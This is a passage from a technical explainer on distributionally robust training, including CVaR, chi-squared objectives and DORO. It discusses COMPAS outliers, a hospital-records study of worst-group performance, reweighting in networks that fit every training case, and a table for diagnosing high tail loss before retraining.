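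They then removed the 200 training cases with the highest losses under ordinary training, retrained, and repeated this five times. On the remaining 4,049 cases, both robust methods became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the labels in this cleaned set barely affected ordinary training but made the robust methods worse and unstable again.

The second test is more convincing because the flipped labels were certainly wrong. The first removed a fifth of the data, and many of those defendants may have had correct records and outcomes that were simply hard to predict. Robust training also puts weight on such cases, so the first test shows that high-loss cases caused the instability but not that they were errors. Zhai and colleagues also used Hashimoto and colleagues' large radius for the chi-squared objective, which would make it more sensitive to a few extreme cases.

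The proposed remedy, DORO, sorts the losses in each batch, drops the highest fraction ε, applies CVaR or the chi-squared measure to the rest, and updates the model. On the original COMPAS data, this improved both accuracy and stability.

The user has to choose ε, which should be at least the true share of outliers. In the four-group example, an ε of 2% discards exactly group D, which has the highest loss. The objective at α = 0.20 falls from 0.40 to 0.32, and group D no longer affects training. DORO can therefore protect small groups from the effects of bad labels only if the groups' losses are lower than the outliers'. Checking the worst labels by hand avoids this problem, as it does in testing.

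### Patient groups and ordinary training

Losses can also be high because the outcome is hard to predict. This may help explain the results of *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, which used three databases of hospital records, the largest with 212,140 patients. The models predicted death in hospital, a stay of a week or more, and readmission within 30 days. The study grouped patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. It compared ordinary training on all patients with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, selecting the model with the best worst-group performance, and five versions of robust training.

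With few exceptions, no method did better than ordinary training, whether overall, on the worst group or on individual groups. Most of the exceptions were small improvements in calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates. When patients were grouped by age, robust training increased the loss of models predicting deaths, especially for younger patients.

These methods used each patient's group membership, so the study did not test CVaR on unknown subpopulations. That makes its result more discouraging, because training on named groups avoids placing weight on arbitrary collections of high-loss patients.

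The group with the highest loss may be a poor target for training, because loss depends partly on the death rate. In the largest database, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 89 died in hospital, compared with 0.7% of those under 30. Predicting the group's death rate for every patient would give a cross-entropy of 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger one. Robust training on the loss therefore concentrates on the older patients. Yet the ordinary model was equally poor at ranking patients by risk in both groups. Within each group, it gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived 73% of the time, compared with 83% overall.

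One version of robust training subtracted an estimate of this difference in difficulty from each group's loss. It harmed performance the least across age bands but still did not improve it consistently. The younger group had only about 170 deaths among 24,638 patients, and reweighting cannot increase that number. The study concludes that improving performance for particular groups may require more data or a less noisy prediction problem.

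### Networks that fit every training case

Large networks can often fit every training case almost perfectly, and then the weights given to the cases may not affect the final model. One example is a linear model with 1,000 coefficients, trained on 100 cases with squared error from a starting point of zero. Each gradient step adds multiples of the cases' feature vectors to the coefficients, so 100 numbers, one for each case, determine the model throughout training. Fitting every label exactly gives 100 equations for these numbers, with only one solution if the feature vectors are linearly independent. Giving group D five times the weight changes how quickly the model fits that group, but gradient descent ends at the same coefficients.

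*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) studies a wide class of methods that reweight training cases, and compares them with empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training. Part of the analysis covers linear classifiers that can separate the training data perfectly, with a loss that approaches zero as the classifier becomes more confident. If each case's weight settles at a positive value, the weighted loss goes to zero and the classifier gets every training case right, whatever the weights were. CVaR does not always meet this condition, because it gives many cases zero weight. But once all the training losses are near zero, CVaR and its higher-order variants are also near zero at every level, so further training can barely reduce them.

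The loss on new patients from group D can still be high. The weights matter at the end of training only if something, such as regularisation, early stopping or a limit on the model's size, stops the model from fitting every training case. The digit and ImageNet experiments are consistent with this, because they trained only linear classifiers on fixed features and limited or penalised the size of the coefficients. Their gains may not carry over to a whole network trained to zero loss.

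### Fewest errors and lowest worst-case error

Under 0–1 loss, changing the objective makes little difference, whatever the model's size. Ordinary and worst-case error rates rank classifiers in the same order until the worst-case rate reaches 1 (as discussed under core attributes), so the classifier with the fewest training errors also minimises the worst-case training error.

Aigner-Horev and colleagues calculate how much data this classifier needs to do well on new cases. When no available classifier is perfect, the number of cases needed to come within ε of the best worst-case error rate grows like 1/ε² for orders up to 2, as in ordinary learning. For a higher order k, it grows like 1/ε^k. Minimising ordinary training errors achieves these rates up to logarithmic factors, and no method can beat them by more than such factors. The best previous guarantee for order 2 was 1/ε⁴, which at ε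 = 0.1 means 10,000 cases instead of 100, ignoring constants.

At order 2 with a smallest share of 20%, an ordinary error rate of 1% gives a worst-case rate of 21%, and 0.1% gives 6.4%. Cutting the ordinary error rate by a factor of ten therefore cuts the worst-case rate by a factor of only about three. The worst-case rate falls even more slowly at higher orders, which is why higher-order measures need more data.

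In practice, developers train classifiers on cross-entropy, for which robust and ordinary training can produce different models. However, Levy and colleagues found that the benefits of robust training appeared mainly in continuous measures such as cross-entropy rather than in accuracy. A developer who cares only about the number of errors should expect less from robust training than the fall in the training objective suggests. The equivalence between robust and ordinary training also does not apply if only chosen core attributes can shift.

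### Diagnosing a high tail loss before retraining

A measure can expose a weakness that minimising it does not repair. Suppose a test finds the loss of 1.0 on group D. The developer can retrain with extra weight on that group and compare its loss on the training cases with its loss on new ones:

| Loss on D in training | Loss on D in new cases | Likely cause | More promising response |
|---|---|---|---|
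| Falls | Falls | The old model favoured other groups | Robust training, if the cost to other groups is acceptable |
| Falls | Stays high | Too few cases to generalise from | More cases from group D, or stronger regularisation |
| Stays high | Stays high | Noisy labels, missing features or too simple a model | Checking labels, recording more features or a more flexible model |

The comparison needs test cases that were not used in training or in choosing the level, order and stopping point. A developer should also report the average loss and the whole CVaR curve, since robust training can lower the curve at one level and raise it at another.

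If retraining does not help, the developer can make the model's predictions more cautious. Löhr and colleagues argue that minimising CVaR is unreliable when the probabilities of rare outcomes are uncertain, because the tail depends on those probabilities. Their method takes a trained network and, for each new case, uses similar training cases to find which outcome probabilities are plausible. It then chooses the prediction with the lowest expected excess loss under the least favourable of those probabilities.

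Suppose that 20% of similar patients had a complication. Under Löhr and colleagues' likelihood rule with a cut-off of 0.15, the plausible rates go up to about 40% if there are 20 similar patients, and up to about 22% if there are 2,000. The prediction is therefore more cautious for a patient unlike most of those in the training data. Löhr and colleagues report that this avoided decisions with very large losses in classification, under distribution shift and in reinforcement learning, with little loss of average performance. For group D, it could make overconfident predictions less harmful, but it would not add the information needed to tell those patients apart.
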